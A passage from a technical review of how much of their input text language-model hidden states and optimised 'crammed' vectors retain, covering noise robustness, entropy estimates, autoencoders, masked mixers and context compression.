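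This is the best evidence so far that larger models do more with tokens from other positions, but it is weaker evidence that they retain more information about those tokens. To recover "gas", a model must know how the word is spelled. A small model's state at "s" could contain all three letters without resembling the embedding of "gas", and the method would count that as a failure. Training probes to predict each preceding letter in models of several sizes would test whether the models retain the letters, separately from whether they recognise the word.

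### How much noise a state can withstand

Adding noise may reveal differences between models that all have perfect recovery scores. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) measured how far they could disturb a layer's states before the text became unrecoverable. They tested BERT, four sizes of GPT-2, and four sizes of Meta's open OPT models, from 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

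They added random noise to the states and measured the disturbance as one minus the correlation between the original and noisy versions. If the noise has variance σ² in each component, this distance is approximately

c = 1 − 1/√(1 + σ²/Var(h)),

where Var(h) is the variance of the original state's components. At a distance of 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the state itself, and at 0.7 it has about ten times. A gradient search then looked for a text whose states matched the noisy ones. The representation size is the largest distance at which fewer than 30% of the recovered tokens are wrong.

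One of the texts was an announcement of a snowboarding tour in New Zealand. These are the shares of tokens that the search got wrong at four layers of BERT, which has 12:

| Distance | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no noise) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 28% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

For this text, the representation size is between 0.4 and 0.8 at all four layers. At layer 9, the search made more mistakes without noise than with a little noise. Noise cannot add information about the text, so the search itself must have caused some of the mistakes made without noise.

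On average across 64 texts, recovery from the lower layers of BERT and OPT-350M was nearly perfect up to a distance of about 0.7. GPT-2 did much worse, though still better than chance. Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-2 Large and OPT-1.3B were among the weaker ones. Onoo and colleagues plotted representation size against width for all the language models and found no systematic relationship.

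In vision models, layers with more components usually tolerated more noise. Depth may explain part of that trend, because the early layers of networks such as VGG19 have far more components than the late ones. VGG19's representation size fell from 0.81 in its first layer to 0.11 in one of its last.

### Robustness and information content

A state can tolerate more noise without containing more information. If one model represents two tokens as 0 and 1, and another represents them as 0 and 10, both states contain one bit. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 would often confuse the first pair but rarely the second. Copying a value into many components also makes it more robust, because averaging the copies reduces the noise, but it adds no information. A model could therefore use extra width to make its states more robust without storing more of the text.

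In principle, extra width should help a good reader. Suppose the states for different tokens are unrelated vectors whose components have a standard deviation of 1. With 768 components, two such states are about √(2 × 768) = 39 apart. A good reader would confuse them only if the noise along the line between them exceeded half that distance. At a correlation distance of 0.7, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of 3.2, so half the distance is about six standard deviations. At GPT-2 XL's width of 1,600, it is about nine.

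GPT-2's poor results therefore suggest that its states are unlike these idealised ones, that the search worked badly, or both. If a few components are far larger than the rest, they dominate the variance, and noise of that size swamps the other components. The search adjusted vocabulary scores through a softmax, an approach that failed almost completely when Qu and colleagues tried it on Llama 7B. Running SIPIT on the noisy states would compare the models better.

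### Does each layer have a fixed bandwidth?

Researchers can study a model's states without recovering any tokens by estimating the states' entropy. Cho and colleagues found that the estimated entropy of each layer's states in Llama 3.2 1B levels off as the text gets longer. They claim that each layer therefore has a fixed bandwidth, but this conclusion depends on what their estimator measures.

Their binary autoencoder multiplies a state by a matrix and turns each result into a 1 if it is zero or more and a 0 if it is negative. A second matrix rebuilds the state from these binary digits. Training reduces the rebuilding error, and also penalises high entropy in the digits and correlations between them. If digit i is 1 for a share p_i of the texts, the entropy estimate is

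Σ [−p_i log₂ p_i − (1 − p_i) log₂(1 − p_i)].

A digit that is 1 half the time adds one bit, and a digit that is 1 for 1% of texts adds 0.08. (The paper's formula has only the first of the two terms. That may be a misprint, since it would count an evenly split digit as half a bit.)

Adding up the digits' entropies gives the right total only if the digits are independent. Two digits that always match would count as two bits but contain one. The training penalty discourages such pairs, but it can miss patterns among three or more digits. For example, if two digits are random and independent, and a third records whether they are equal, no pair is correlated, but the sum is three bits when the true entropy is two. The code can also miss information. When Cho and colleagues used it to compress states, the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original states ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, where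 1 would mean the same direction. The estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

The method was accurate on artificial vectors built from up to 512 independent binary choices, but real model states may not have such a simple structure. Cho and colleagues also fed Llama sequences in which each token was chosen at random from the same two, so that r tokens contained exactly r bits. They acknowledge that this is a weak check, because nobody knows how many of those bits a state keeps.

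For ordinary text, all the estimates were below 700 bits, about 2% of a state's 32,768 bits. But 18 bits are enough to give each of the 262,144 sampled texts a different label, so the sample is too small to confirm that the digits vary independently enough to contain hundreds of bits.

Even if the estimates are right, a plateau does not prove that there is a fixed limit, because entropy would also level off if the model could represent more information but doing so wasn't useful. The plateau was higher in deeper layers even though every layer has the same width, so width alone cannot determine its height.

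Repeating the measurement on less predictable text, which contains more bits per token, would test the claim. If bandwidth is fixed, entropy should level off at the same height after fewer tokens. A higher plateau would mean that the original plateau reflected the text and the model's use of it. The same measurement on wider models would show whether the plateau rises with width, but Cho and colleagues measured how entropy changes with prefix length only in the 1B model.

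## Vectors optimised to make a frozen model reproduce a text

Probes and entropy estimates examine states that a model has computed from a text. In other experiments, researchers optimise a vector for a chosen text, then test whether the model can write out the text from that vector alone.

### How cramming works

The procedure, known as cramming, starts with a trained model whose weights stay fixed. The researchers put a free vector e, of the model's width d, where the first token's embedding would normally go. They choose a target text x_1, …, x_n and use gradient descent on the components of e to reduce

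L(e) = −Σ log p(x_i | e, x_1, …, x_{i−1}).

The vector e is optimised to reduce the frozen model's prediction loss on the text when e comes before it. Each text needs its own vector, which can take thousands of optimisation steps to find. In the final test, the model receives only e and generates text by repeatedly adding its most probable next token to the input.

Cramming measures how much a model can recover from a vector, not how much it stores in its own hidden states. Gradient descent can correct the vector repeatedly using the whole text, whereas a model computes the hidden states for a prompt in one pass. The vector also enters before the first layer, so every layer can process it. No layers remain to process a last-token state taken after the final layer.

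### How much text one vector can hold

Kuratov and colleagues used passages from old books, fan fiction published after October 2024, and strings of random words. They tried 50 book passages at each length and counted a length as recovered if token accuracy reached 99%. They measured accuracy with teacher forcing, which means that the model sees the correct earlier tokens even if it would have got them wrong. These are the longest texts recovered from one vector, in tokens:

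| Model | Width | Books | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia 410M | 1,024 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 141 |
| OLMo 1B | 2,048 | 384 | 249 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

Some of the books were probably in the models' training data, but the models reproduced the new fan fiction equally well. Random words were harder to reproduce, because a model cannot use the patterns of English to predict them.

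A model can reproduce longer texts when given more vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) also found that the length of text reproduced grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors, from one to five. The test required an exact match in free generation, and success fell sharply once the text passed a critical length.

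### A limit in bits

Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit depends on how unpredictable a text is, not on its length. They measured a vector's contribution as information gain, the number of bits by which the vector lowers the model's total loss on the text.

For each model, the vector could reduce a text's loss by up to a roughly constant maximum. If the loss without the vector was below that maximum, the model could reproduce the text perfectly. If it was above, the vector reduced the loss by about the maximum. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average reduction was almost the same on books (4,866 bits) as on random words (4,541 bits), even though the longest random text had half as many tokens as the longest book passage.

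The nominal capacity of a vector this wide is 65,536 bits, so the share that the model can use is

4,866 / 65,536 = 7.4%.

If each component holds 10.46 bits, as estimated earlier for normally distributed values, the share is 11%. Kuratov and colleagues calculate that the plain text would take 0.8 times as much computer storage as the vector that reproduces it.

The paper also measures capacity use in tokens, which gives a higher figure. The vector lets the 8B model predict 1,094 more tokens correctly, or 28% of the counting bound of about 3,860 tokens. But that bound is for arbitrary tokens, which take more bits to encode than ordinary text.

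Even so, these vectors hold far more than decoders have recovered from the states that models normally compute. By the earlier estimate, Badger's decoders recover three to five tokens from the final state of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, while Llama 3.2 1B can reproduce hundreds from an optimised vector. A vector of that width can therefore hold many more tokens, so its size doesn't explain the low figure for the model's own states.

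### When 99% accuracy is not enough

A model may be unable to generate a text even when it predicts 99% of the tokens correctly under teacher forcing. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) optimised vectors for 1,568-token passages until Llama 3.1 8B predicted 99.1% of the tokens correctly. In free generation, it got only 0.4% right. The errors were mostly in the first two tokens, and a wrong start caused the rest of the text to diverge from the original.

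Their alternative begins with the first token alone. Once the model predicts it correctly, they add the second token and continue optimising from the same vector. They repeat this until the search fails. With the 8B model, this method reached an average of 1,438 tokens, all predicted correctly under teacher forcing.

In free generation, the model still got only about 70% of tokens right. The search stops as soon as the correct token has the highest score, even if its lead is tiny. Rounding errors can reverse that lead because they depend on the order of addition, which changes with the text's length. When Tarasov and colleagues required a lead of 1 point and gave extra weight to tokens that fell short, the 8B model generated every token correctly, but the average text length fell to 700 tokens.

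### Exact reproduction and model size

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, counted how many texts each model could reproduce exactly. They used 20 short and 20 long passages from an English blog about language models, and 20 passages from a Spanish university website:

| Model | Parameters | English, about 23 tokens | English, about 213 tokens | Spanish, about 237 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
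| GPT-2 | 137 million | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 75% | 5% | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.21 billion | 85% | 35% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.03 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The success rate rises with model size, but a lack of room in the vector cannot be the main reason smaller models fail. Llama 3.2 1B failed on a quarter of the 23-token texts, although Tarasov and colleagues fitted an average of 402 tokens into one vector for the same model. The search must have missed vectors that would have worked.

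Sastre and Rosá limited each search to 3,000 steps. On the short texts, the searches took an average of 1,120 steps for the 1B model and 147 for the 8B model. If the 1B model's five failures each used all 3,000 steps, its successes averaged about 490, more than three times the 8B model's average. They also used a larger step size for the 8B model because they found that it worked better.

### Does width explain the gain?

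Random words offer the best test of width, because a better knowledge of English helps little with them. Dividing Kuratov and colleagues' information gains by the width gives:

| Model | Width | Gain on random words (bits) | Bits per component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 2,265 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 3,383 | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 4,541 | 1.11 |

Within this family, the gain is almost exactly proportional to width. Kuratov and colleagues instead attributed the 8B model's higher capacity to its additional parameters, because they listed the 3B model's vectors as equally wide, at 4,096. The 3B model's width is actually 3,072, and with that figure, width alone accounts for the difference on random words.

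The rule does not hold for other families. OLMo 1B and Pythia 1.4B have the same width and vocabulary size, but OLMo gained 1,852 bits on random words and Pythia 1,108. In the Pythia family, the gain per component fell from 0.65 bits in the smallest model to 0.40 in the largest.

Tarasov and colleagues tested width more directly by cutting three SmolLM2 models down to eight layers each and briefly retraining them. At widths of 576, 960 and 2,048, the shortened models reproduced 42, 85 and 429 tokens. The number of tokens grew tenfold while the width grew less than fourfold, so something besides vector size must have helped, possibly the extra parameters that a wider model has in each layer.

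Depth also affects capacity. Qwen3 8B reproduced 119 tokens with only its first layer, 304 with four layers, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. The vector had the same width throughout, so the extra layers must have made more of its contents readable. Capacity did not always rise with depth and size, although Tarasov and colleagues say it does. SmolLM2 1.7B did better with eight layers than with its full 24, perhaps because only the shortened version had the extra training. It also did better than the larger SmolLM3 3B at every depth where they tested both.

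### Does a better language model need fewer bits?

The longest book passage that Llama 3.1 8B reproduces is three times as long as Llama 3.2 1B's, while its width and its gain on random words are only twice as large. The larger model's better prediction probably explains much of the remaining increase. In Tarasov and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, the vectors supplied about 3.7 bits per token to the 1B model and 2.8 to the 8B model. But the 8B model's passages were longer, which also makes their later tokens easier to predict.

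Less predictable tokens also tended to take more optimisation steps to add. In four models from different families, the rank correlation between a token's surprisal and the number of steps was between 0.44 and 0.59.

An optimised vector can make a model reproduce a text even when the model could not predict ordinary text. Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the transformer layers of SmolLM2 1.7B with random ones, keeping only the trained input embeddings and output matrix. An optimised vector still made this model reproduce 148 tokens, compared with 335 for the intact model. Randomising only the output matrix reduced the number to 33.

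In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had models predict every token of a text at once, without seeing any of them. The input was one vector e followed by many copies of a second vector m. The three Llama models, from smallest to largest, reproduced 362, 512 and 724 tokens of book text. The largest is twice as wide as the smallest and reproduced twice as many tokens. The three Pythia models showed no such trend, reproducing 128, 167 and 128 tokens.

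Copies of a single vector failed even on two-token texts, with 45% accuracy. All the states are identical, as they are for repeated tokens in a model with rotary encodings, so the model must predict the same token at every position. When e is placed in front of the copies, the share of attention e receives can change from one position to the next, so the states can differ.

### Is it easier to find vectors for larger models?

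Cramming gives only a lower limit on what a model can read, and a better search can raise that limit considerably. Kuratov and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every model. Tarasov and colleagues' method reached 188 tokens with Pythia 1.4B at that rate, close to the 160 in the first table, and 544 tokens at a rate of 0.5.

Kuratov and colleagues suggested that the larger Pythia models use less of their capacity because they are undertrained, but the learning rate is at least as plausible an explanation. The choice of learning rate can also exaggerate the effect of size. At the 0.5 rate that suited Pythia 1.4B, the 160M model reproduced only 11 tokens, although Kuratov and colleagues had recovered 80 from it with a looser criterion. The larger model's advantage is therefore twofold in their study and fiftyfold in the one that used the 0.5 rate.

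Another change to the search had a similar effect. Instead of adjusting e directly, Tarasov and colleagues wrote it as

e = Wz + b,

where z has 256 components, and optimised W, z and b together. Since b can be any vector of width d, this form allows exactly the same vectors as before. Yet the average length rose from 335 to 957 tokens in SmolLM2 1.7B and, with a 32-component z, from 214 to 697 in Gemma 3 4B. The gain must come from an easier search. By comparison, going from Llama 3.2 1B to the 3B model raised the length from 402 to 902 tokens.

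Width, prediction and ease of search therefore seem to contribute to the advantage of larger models. The random-word results are good evidence that width contributes in the Llama family, but nobody has compared model sizes on random text with the search tuned separately for each model.

### Many vectors for one text

Optimising vectors for the same text more than once can produce very different results. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors for 64-token passages from different random starting points, and two vectors for the same passage were often no more similar than vectors for different passages. Moving in a straight line from one to the other introduced errors in the reproduced text. Tarasov and colleagues used the same starting point but different learning rates, and the resulting vectors were about 1.5 times as far from each other as from the starting point.

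The vectors also become more fragile as the text gets longer. In a two-dimensional slice around the search path, the area with over 90% accuracy shrank about a hundredfold between the start and end of the search. *CoRoVA* (2025), a paper on a code-completion system, reports both problems from an attempt to train a small network to produce such vectors from text. Identical texts had widely separated vectors, small changes to a vector often produced a completely different text, and the network could only memorise its training examples.

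Mezentsev and Oseledets are more optimistic about their two-vector version. Reconstruction failed along straight lines between solutions there too, but they found curves between solutions for the same text along which it still worked. These curves were at most 1.2 times as long as the straight line. Bondarenko and Palkin (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, found that the vector m tends to carry more of the text's meaning than e. They could also make the vectors reflect similarities between texts without making reconstruction less accurate.

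### Can a model use the text in other ways?

Sastre and Rosá could not get their models to use the stored text for anything except reproducing it. Tarasov and colleagues found that a crammed vector can even interfere with a model's use of text already in its input. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the right ending for a passage and where guessing would score 25%. The model scored 62% with the passage alone, but 41% when they put a crammed vector for the passage in front of it.

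The effect was much worse when the vector replaced the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the model scored 63% with the ordinary prompt but gave no readable answers when the worked examples and question were compressed into one vector. Adding a random vector to the ordinary prompt hardly changed the score, so the presence of an unfamiliar vector did not cause the failure. One likely reason is that the search had trained the vector to make the model recite the question, not to answer it.

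To find where the interference happens, Tarasov and colleagues blocked attention to the vector in some layers of the 8B model. Blocking it in the first several layers brought the HellaSwag score back to normal but destroyed the reconstruction. Blocking it in individual late layers, where the vector received the most attention, changed little. They conclude that the vector steers the model towards a particular output without giving it a usable representation of the text's meaning. This does not undermine the capacity measurements, since the vector still determines the text, but it limits what they imply about ordinary hidden states.

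Such vectors are also hard to produce quickly. *GradMem* (2026) trains a model to produce them in one or two gradient steps, and the original frozen model then reads them. With two steps, Llama 3.2 3B stored 32 tokens in one vector at 99% accuracy, compared with the 902 tokens that Tarasov and colleagues reached through a long search.

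## Training models to keep their input

A single vector can hold hundreds of tokens if gradient descent fits it to the text, but trained decoders recover only a few tokens from the last-token states of ordinary language models. This may be because next-token prediction doesn't train models to store the whole text in their last state. Researchers have tested this by changing the training objective, or how a model moves information between positions, while keeping its size roughly the same.

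### The same encoder with a different goal

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder, trained together. The encoder reads a text and produces one vector, which in these experiments is the final layer's state at the last token. The decoder receives only that vector and predicts the token at every position, so the encoder learns to put as much of the text as possible into the vector.

Badger trained small autoencoders on 512-token passages of web text, along with encoders of the same design that learned only to predict the next token. One design was a transformer of width 512. The other was a masked mixer of width 1,024, which uses fixed weights in place of attention. These are the token accuracies:

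| Encoder | Masked mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Next-token training, new decoder | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Autoencoder training, new decoder | 77.0% | 33.5% |
| Autoencoder training, original decoder | 91.8% | 43.3% |
| Autoencoder training, original decoder, 256-token texts | 99.6% | 95.4% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison, because in both cases Badger froze the encoder and trained a new decoder on it. The new decoder recovered 15 points less from the mixer than the original decoder did. Badger considers this underestimate minor, but it shows that the test can miss information.

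Even the transformer's 43.3% is a substantial share of the text. Small causal models in the same study predicted about 42% of next tokens correctly when given the preceding tokens, whereas the autoencoder's decoder is given no tokens.

The mixer's vector also holds a lot of information per component. Its decoder had a remaining loss of 0.29 nats per token, while Badger and Neligeorge report a loss of about 2.6 for a causal model trained with similar compute. By this comparison, the vector supplies 3.3 bits per token, or about 1,700 bits for a full passage and 1.7 bits per component. The Llama vectors that Kuratov and colleagues optimised supplied about 1.1 bits per component. A better language model would predict more of the text without the vector, which would lower the mixer's figure, but an encoder can evidently produce an information-dense vector in a single pass.

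Further training can undo this. When Badger trained the mixer autoencoder's encoder to match search queries with documents, a new decoder's accuracy fell to 5.5%, the same as for next-token training.

### Why predicting the next token does not reward storage

Suppose two letters differ only in their dates, and both end with "Yours". The next token is probably "sincerely" in either case, so recording the date in the final state does not help a model predict it.

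Next-token training does not reward erasing the date either. A faint trace of it can remain, which is enough for the two states to differ, as the injectivity theorem requires.

The argument is strongest for the final layer's last state, which is used only to predict one token. States in earlier layers also supply information to later positions, so storing more of the text there may be useful. Rep2Text got better results in the middle layers of Llama models, which fits this explanation, but Gemma 7B did not show the same pattern.

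Badger also tested a design that splits a text into chunks and uses an encoder to turn each earlier chunk into one vector. The decoder sees the tokens of the current chunk but can use earlier chunks only through their vectors. Even so, next-token training produced encoders that stored little more of their input than ordinary causal models do. A rough summary of the earlier text may provide most of the benefit for prediction, with the exact wording seldom needed.

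### Random tokens as a control

A vector with at least as many components as the text has tokens could store each token in its own component, which would work on any sequence, including gibberish. To check for this, Badger gave the trained autoencoders sequences of random tokens, and their loss was far higher than on web text. On web pages about mathematics, which differ only slightly from the training data, their loss was much lower than on random tokens. The encoders therefore rely on regularities in real text.

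Mixer autoencoders trained on random tokens from the start learned nothing, probably because training is hard to get going without simple patterns to learn first. On real text, a decoder can improve by first learning common words and phrases. The counting bound does not explain the failure. With a vocabulary of about 8,000, 512 random tokens contain some 6,600 bits, and a vector of width 1,024 has 16,384 bits at 16 bits per component. Even at the density reached on web text, the vector could hold about 130 random tokens.

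### Training for storage and prediction together

A model can learn both goals if training adds their losses:

L = L_next + L_copy.

L_next is the usual next-token loss. L_copy is the loss for reproducing 512 earlier tokens, which reach the decoder only as vectors, each covering 256 tokens. In the ordinary copying task, the decoder also sees the correct copied tokens up to that point. In "blank" copying it sees only the vectors. Badger's results, with encoder and decoder trained together, were:

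| Training goal | Next-token accuracy | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Next token and copying | 42.1% | 86.1% |
| Next token and blank copying | 41.5% | 50.6% (blank) |

Without training on copying, the model copied no better than it predicted ordinary text, which suggests that it barely used the vectors. Adding the copying loss nearly doubled copying accuracy and reduced next-token accuracy by about one percentage point. Blank copying was much harder because the decoder had to get all its information from the vectors.

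Decoders did not always use the text stored in the vectors they received. Badger attached a frozen encoder from an autoencoder to a new decoder and trained the decoder to copy. The encoder's vectors contained almost the whole text but gave no benefit. He suspected that the decoder had learned to predict each token from the visible ones instead. Training it on blank copying first forced it to use the vectors, and it then learned ordinary copying well.

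Training a model on prediction as well as reconstruction may improve its reconstructions. *When Less is More* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model that compresses text into one vector for every four tokens. Its reconstructions were scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences they share with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.95 when reconstruction and prediction had equal weight in training, 0.90 when reconstruction had nine tenths of the weight, and 0.87 when prediction had nine tenths.

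### Replacing attention with fixed weights

Attention computes its weights afresh for each text. A masked mixer instead learns one set of weights during training and uses it for every text:

a_i = Σ w_ij x_j, summing over all j ≤ i.

Here x_j is the vector at position j, and w_ij is a learned weight that depends only on positions i and j. The weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. The mask sets the weights for later positions to zero. A feedforward network then processes each position separately, as in a transformer.

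In a transformer, the third token might attend mostly to the first token in one text and mostly to the second in another. A masked mixer gives those positions the same weights in both texts, so it cannot select a token by its content in a single mixing step, and it works only up to a fixed text length.

Badger's hypothesis was that this design would avoid the information loss he attributes to attention. Fixed mixing is easier to reverse. With two positions, it gives

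a_1 = w_11 x_1 and a_2 = w_21 x_1 + w_22 x_2.

If w_11 and w_22 are not zero, the first equation gives x_1, and the second then gives x_2. In attention, the weights depend on the unknown vectors, so there is no equally simple solution.

### Inversion before and after training

Badger used gradient searches on small models to reconstruct the input from the last layer. Before training, the reconstructions were almost perfect for mixers and very poor for transformers. Badger then trained both designs on children's stories. The larger mixers stayed accurate, and the transformers improved somewhat. The gap narrowed substantially with about ten times as much training, and it also narrowed on a larger collection of web text.

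Badger suggests that next-token prediction favours some intermediate level of accuracy, which the two designs approach, one from above and the other from below. They converged slowly, especially in larger models, so results after a short training run partly reflect how the models started out.

When the search used only the last-token state, mixers reconstructed short texts much more accurately than transformers did, but neither design accurately reconstructed texts of 512 tokens. Mixers trained on web text became less accurate as their training texts got longer.

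These comparisons put the transformers at a disadvantage. All of them had 32 attention heads, which left only 8 components per head in the comparison at width 256. Badger later found that 4 heads trained much better. The gradient search may also favour mixers, since it failed on GPT-2 small even though SIPIT recovered every token from that transformer.

### Prediction and retrieval

Mixers learned next-token prediction more efficiently than transformers on texts shorter than 512 tokens, but less efficiently on longer ones. On mathematical web pages, a transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 1.39, compared with 1.79 for a mixer of the same width and 1.53 for one twice as wide. The transformer had about as much computing time as the wider mixer and twice as much as the narrower one.

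The order was reversed when the models had to match a short summary to the passage it described. At a width of 512, the mixer chose correctly among 32 candidates 81.2% of the time and the transformer 66.2%. After training on more examples, these were the results for a wider mixer, the transformer and e5 Mistral Instruct, a much larger retrieval model:

| Model | Width | 32 candidates | 8,192 candidates |
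|---|---|---|---|
| Masked mixer | 1,024 | 98.2% | 70.6% |
| Transformer | 512 | 95.0% | 50.4% |
| e5 Mistral Instruct | 4,096 | 95.1% | 68.8% |

The mixer had trained on the same kind of summaries as those in the test, but e5 Mistral Instruct had not. On summaries of general web text, e5 Mistral Instruct, the larger model, scored about 100% with 32 candidates, and a mixer scored 92.8%.

Badger attributes the mixer's lead over the transformer to the mixer keeping more of the input. Two of Badger's other results count against this explanation. After retrieval training, a new decoder recovered 5.5% of tokens from a mixer and 5.3% from a transformer. Longer pretraining of a mixer autoencoder lowered its reconstruction loss from 2.18 to 1.38, but its later retrieval accuracy among 8,192 candidates rose only from 64.5% to 65.0%. Mixers may produce vectors that are easier to compare but don't store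 more recoverable tokens.

### Does attention itself lose the text?

The first transformer autoencoders did far worse than mixer ones, which seemed to support Badger's hypothesis. Badger and Neligeorge traced much of the problem to the decoder, which received a copy of the encoder's vector at every position. With the rotary position encodings their transformers used, identical inputs produce identical states at every position, as happens when a prompt repeats one token, so the decoder has to predict the same token everywhere. Mixers don't have this problem because their weights differ between positions.

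To fix this, they gave each position a different window of the vector's components, passed through a learned projection. Transformer autoencoders then trained far better. Combining the two designs showed that the poor training came from transformer decoders, not transformer encoders. Attention could therefore encode the text in a vector, but the decoder had been unable to recover the text from it.

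With this change, Badger and Neligeorge found that transformer and mixer autoencoders of identical size trained with similar efficiency after accounting for the mixers' higher speed. Badger's later experiments also used the improved decoder input but still showed a large gap, 33.5% against 77.0%. The mixer in those experiments was twice as wide as the transformer, so at 512 tokens it had two components per token and the transformer had one. At 256 tokens the transformer also had two, and its accuracy was 95.4%, slightly above the mixer's 91.8% at 512 tokens. Width could therefore explain much of the gap, although shorter texts may be easier for other reasons.

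The decoders also differed, because each encoder had a decoder of its own kind. The evidence that attention itself loses the text is therefore weak, and most of it comes from one researcher's small models.

### Small transformers that compress sentences

A separate study gives a clear counterexample. Belcak and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Tiny Transformers Excel at Sentence Compression*, trained transformer autoencoders on 96 million sentences from Wikipedia and books. The encoder and decoder had one to three layers each, and only one vector passed between them. These are the token accuracies on new sentences:

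| Layers in each part | Width 768 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.3% | 74.1% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 95.4% |

Adding a second layer helped much more than widening the vector. Width made a difference of nine points with one layer but less than two points with three layers.

Accuracy fell as sentences got longer, but deeper models stayed above 95% up to greater lengths. On the longest sentences, the one-layer model got about 35% to 40% of tokens right. Many errors repeated a word from elsewhere in the sentence, and errors were more likely in sentences with several rare terms. One reconstruction changed "Richard de Bury" to "Richard de Evelyn".

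The sentences averaged only 25 tokens, so even the narrowest vector had about 30 components per token. The study shows that attention can compress a sentence accurately, but it does not test the 512-token passages that Badger's transformer did poorly on.

### Larger compressors

Recent work on context compression tests larger encoders. Context compression replaces a long prompt with a few vectors to save memory and computing time. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reports 98.4% precision in reconstructing texts of 1,200 to 1,300 tokens from 64 vectors, or about 20 tokens per vector.

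Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, compared four sizes of Qwen3 by how well they answered questions from compressed passages. A score of 0% below means no better than having no passage, and 100% means as good as having the full text. The percentages follow from their average scores for a method that averages neighbouring states:

| Qwen3 model | 4 tokens per vector | 16 tokens per vector | 128 tokens per vector |
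|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 93% | 68% | 37% |
| 1.7B | 94% | 74% | 41% |
| 4B | 94% | 78% | 44% |
| 8B | 95% | 80% | 48% |

One paper concludes that larger models retain more information under compression. But its encoder and decoder grew together, so part of the gain may come from a better decoder.

*When Less is More* isolates the encoder by keeping an 8-billion-parameter decoder fixed. It gives BLEU scores for the reconstructions and the share of correct answers to questions about altered facts, such as a passage stating that Einstein was born in France:

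| Encoder | BLEU, 4 tokens per vector | BLEU, 16 | BLEU, 64 | Altered facts, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 82% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 65% |

Encoder size made little difference to BLEU at 4 or 16 tokens per vector but made a clear difference at 64. The largest encoders did worse on text with altered facts, and the paper attributes this to the encoders replacing the text's claims with facts learned in training.

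That result is somewhat uncertain. At 4 tokens per vector, the 90B encoder had a BLEU of 0.97 on web text, but only 59% of answers about details of such text were correct. The 1B encoder had a lower BLEU, 0.94, but 78% of answers were correct. For these scores to be consistent, the 90B encoder's few errors would have to fall mostly on the words that the questions were about. Encoders of all sizes were also trained with the same procedure, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

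Using more vectors does not always help. *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) tested several fixed numbers of vectors on texts of different lengths. With 1,024 vectors, BLEU on texts under 1,000 characters was only 0.68, mainly because the decoder often continued past the end of the text with meaningless filler. With 256 vectors, the model did well at every length.

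Even with the same model, how much of the input can be recovered depends on the compression method. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) used Badger's test on compressors built from Llama 3.2 3B, with a decoder trained from scratch. The decoder recovered much more of the input when it was compressed with the paper's own method than with two older ones.

Researchers disagree about which kind of attention works best in a compressor. Feldman and Artzi got better results with bidirectional attention. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, found a lower loss with causal attention, both in small models trained from scratch and in larger ones built from pretrained models.

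### How size compares with goal and architecture

Badger's 512-token test allows a rough comparison of training goal, model size and architecture. Autoencoder training raised the transformer's accuracy by 28 points and the mixer's by 71. Released models with next-token training gained almost nothing from size. A Llama model with 14 times as many parameters as the small transformer, and over a thousand times as much training compute, scored 5.3%, compared with the small transformer's 5.0%. The models had different vocabularies, so the exact difference means little, but it is far smaller than the effect of the training goal. Switching from transformer to mixer raised autoencoder accuracy by up to 44 points, though the mixer's extra width probably accounts for much of that.

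Size matters more when a model is trained to store its input. In Belcak and Wattenhofer's experiments, going from one layer to three raised accuracy by 28 points at the smaller width. In the larger compressors, extra size helped much more when each vector had to represent many tokens than when it had to represent few.

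## Copying tests: transferring a token when it is needed

An ordinary transformer can use what it computed at every earlier position, whereas a compressor has to fit a text into a few vectors before its decoder starts generating text. Attention can bring the 500th token of a prompt to the current position when it is needed, even if the last-token state contained no information about that token beforehand.

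### The key-value cache

Later positions can use a token only through the key and value vectors that each layer computes for it. Software saves these vectors in a key-value cache and reuses them for every new token.

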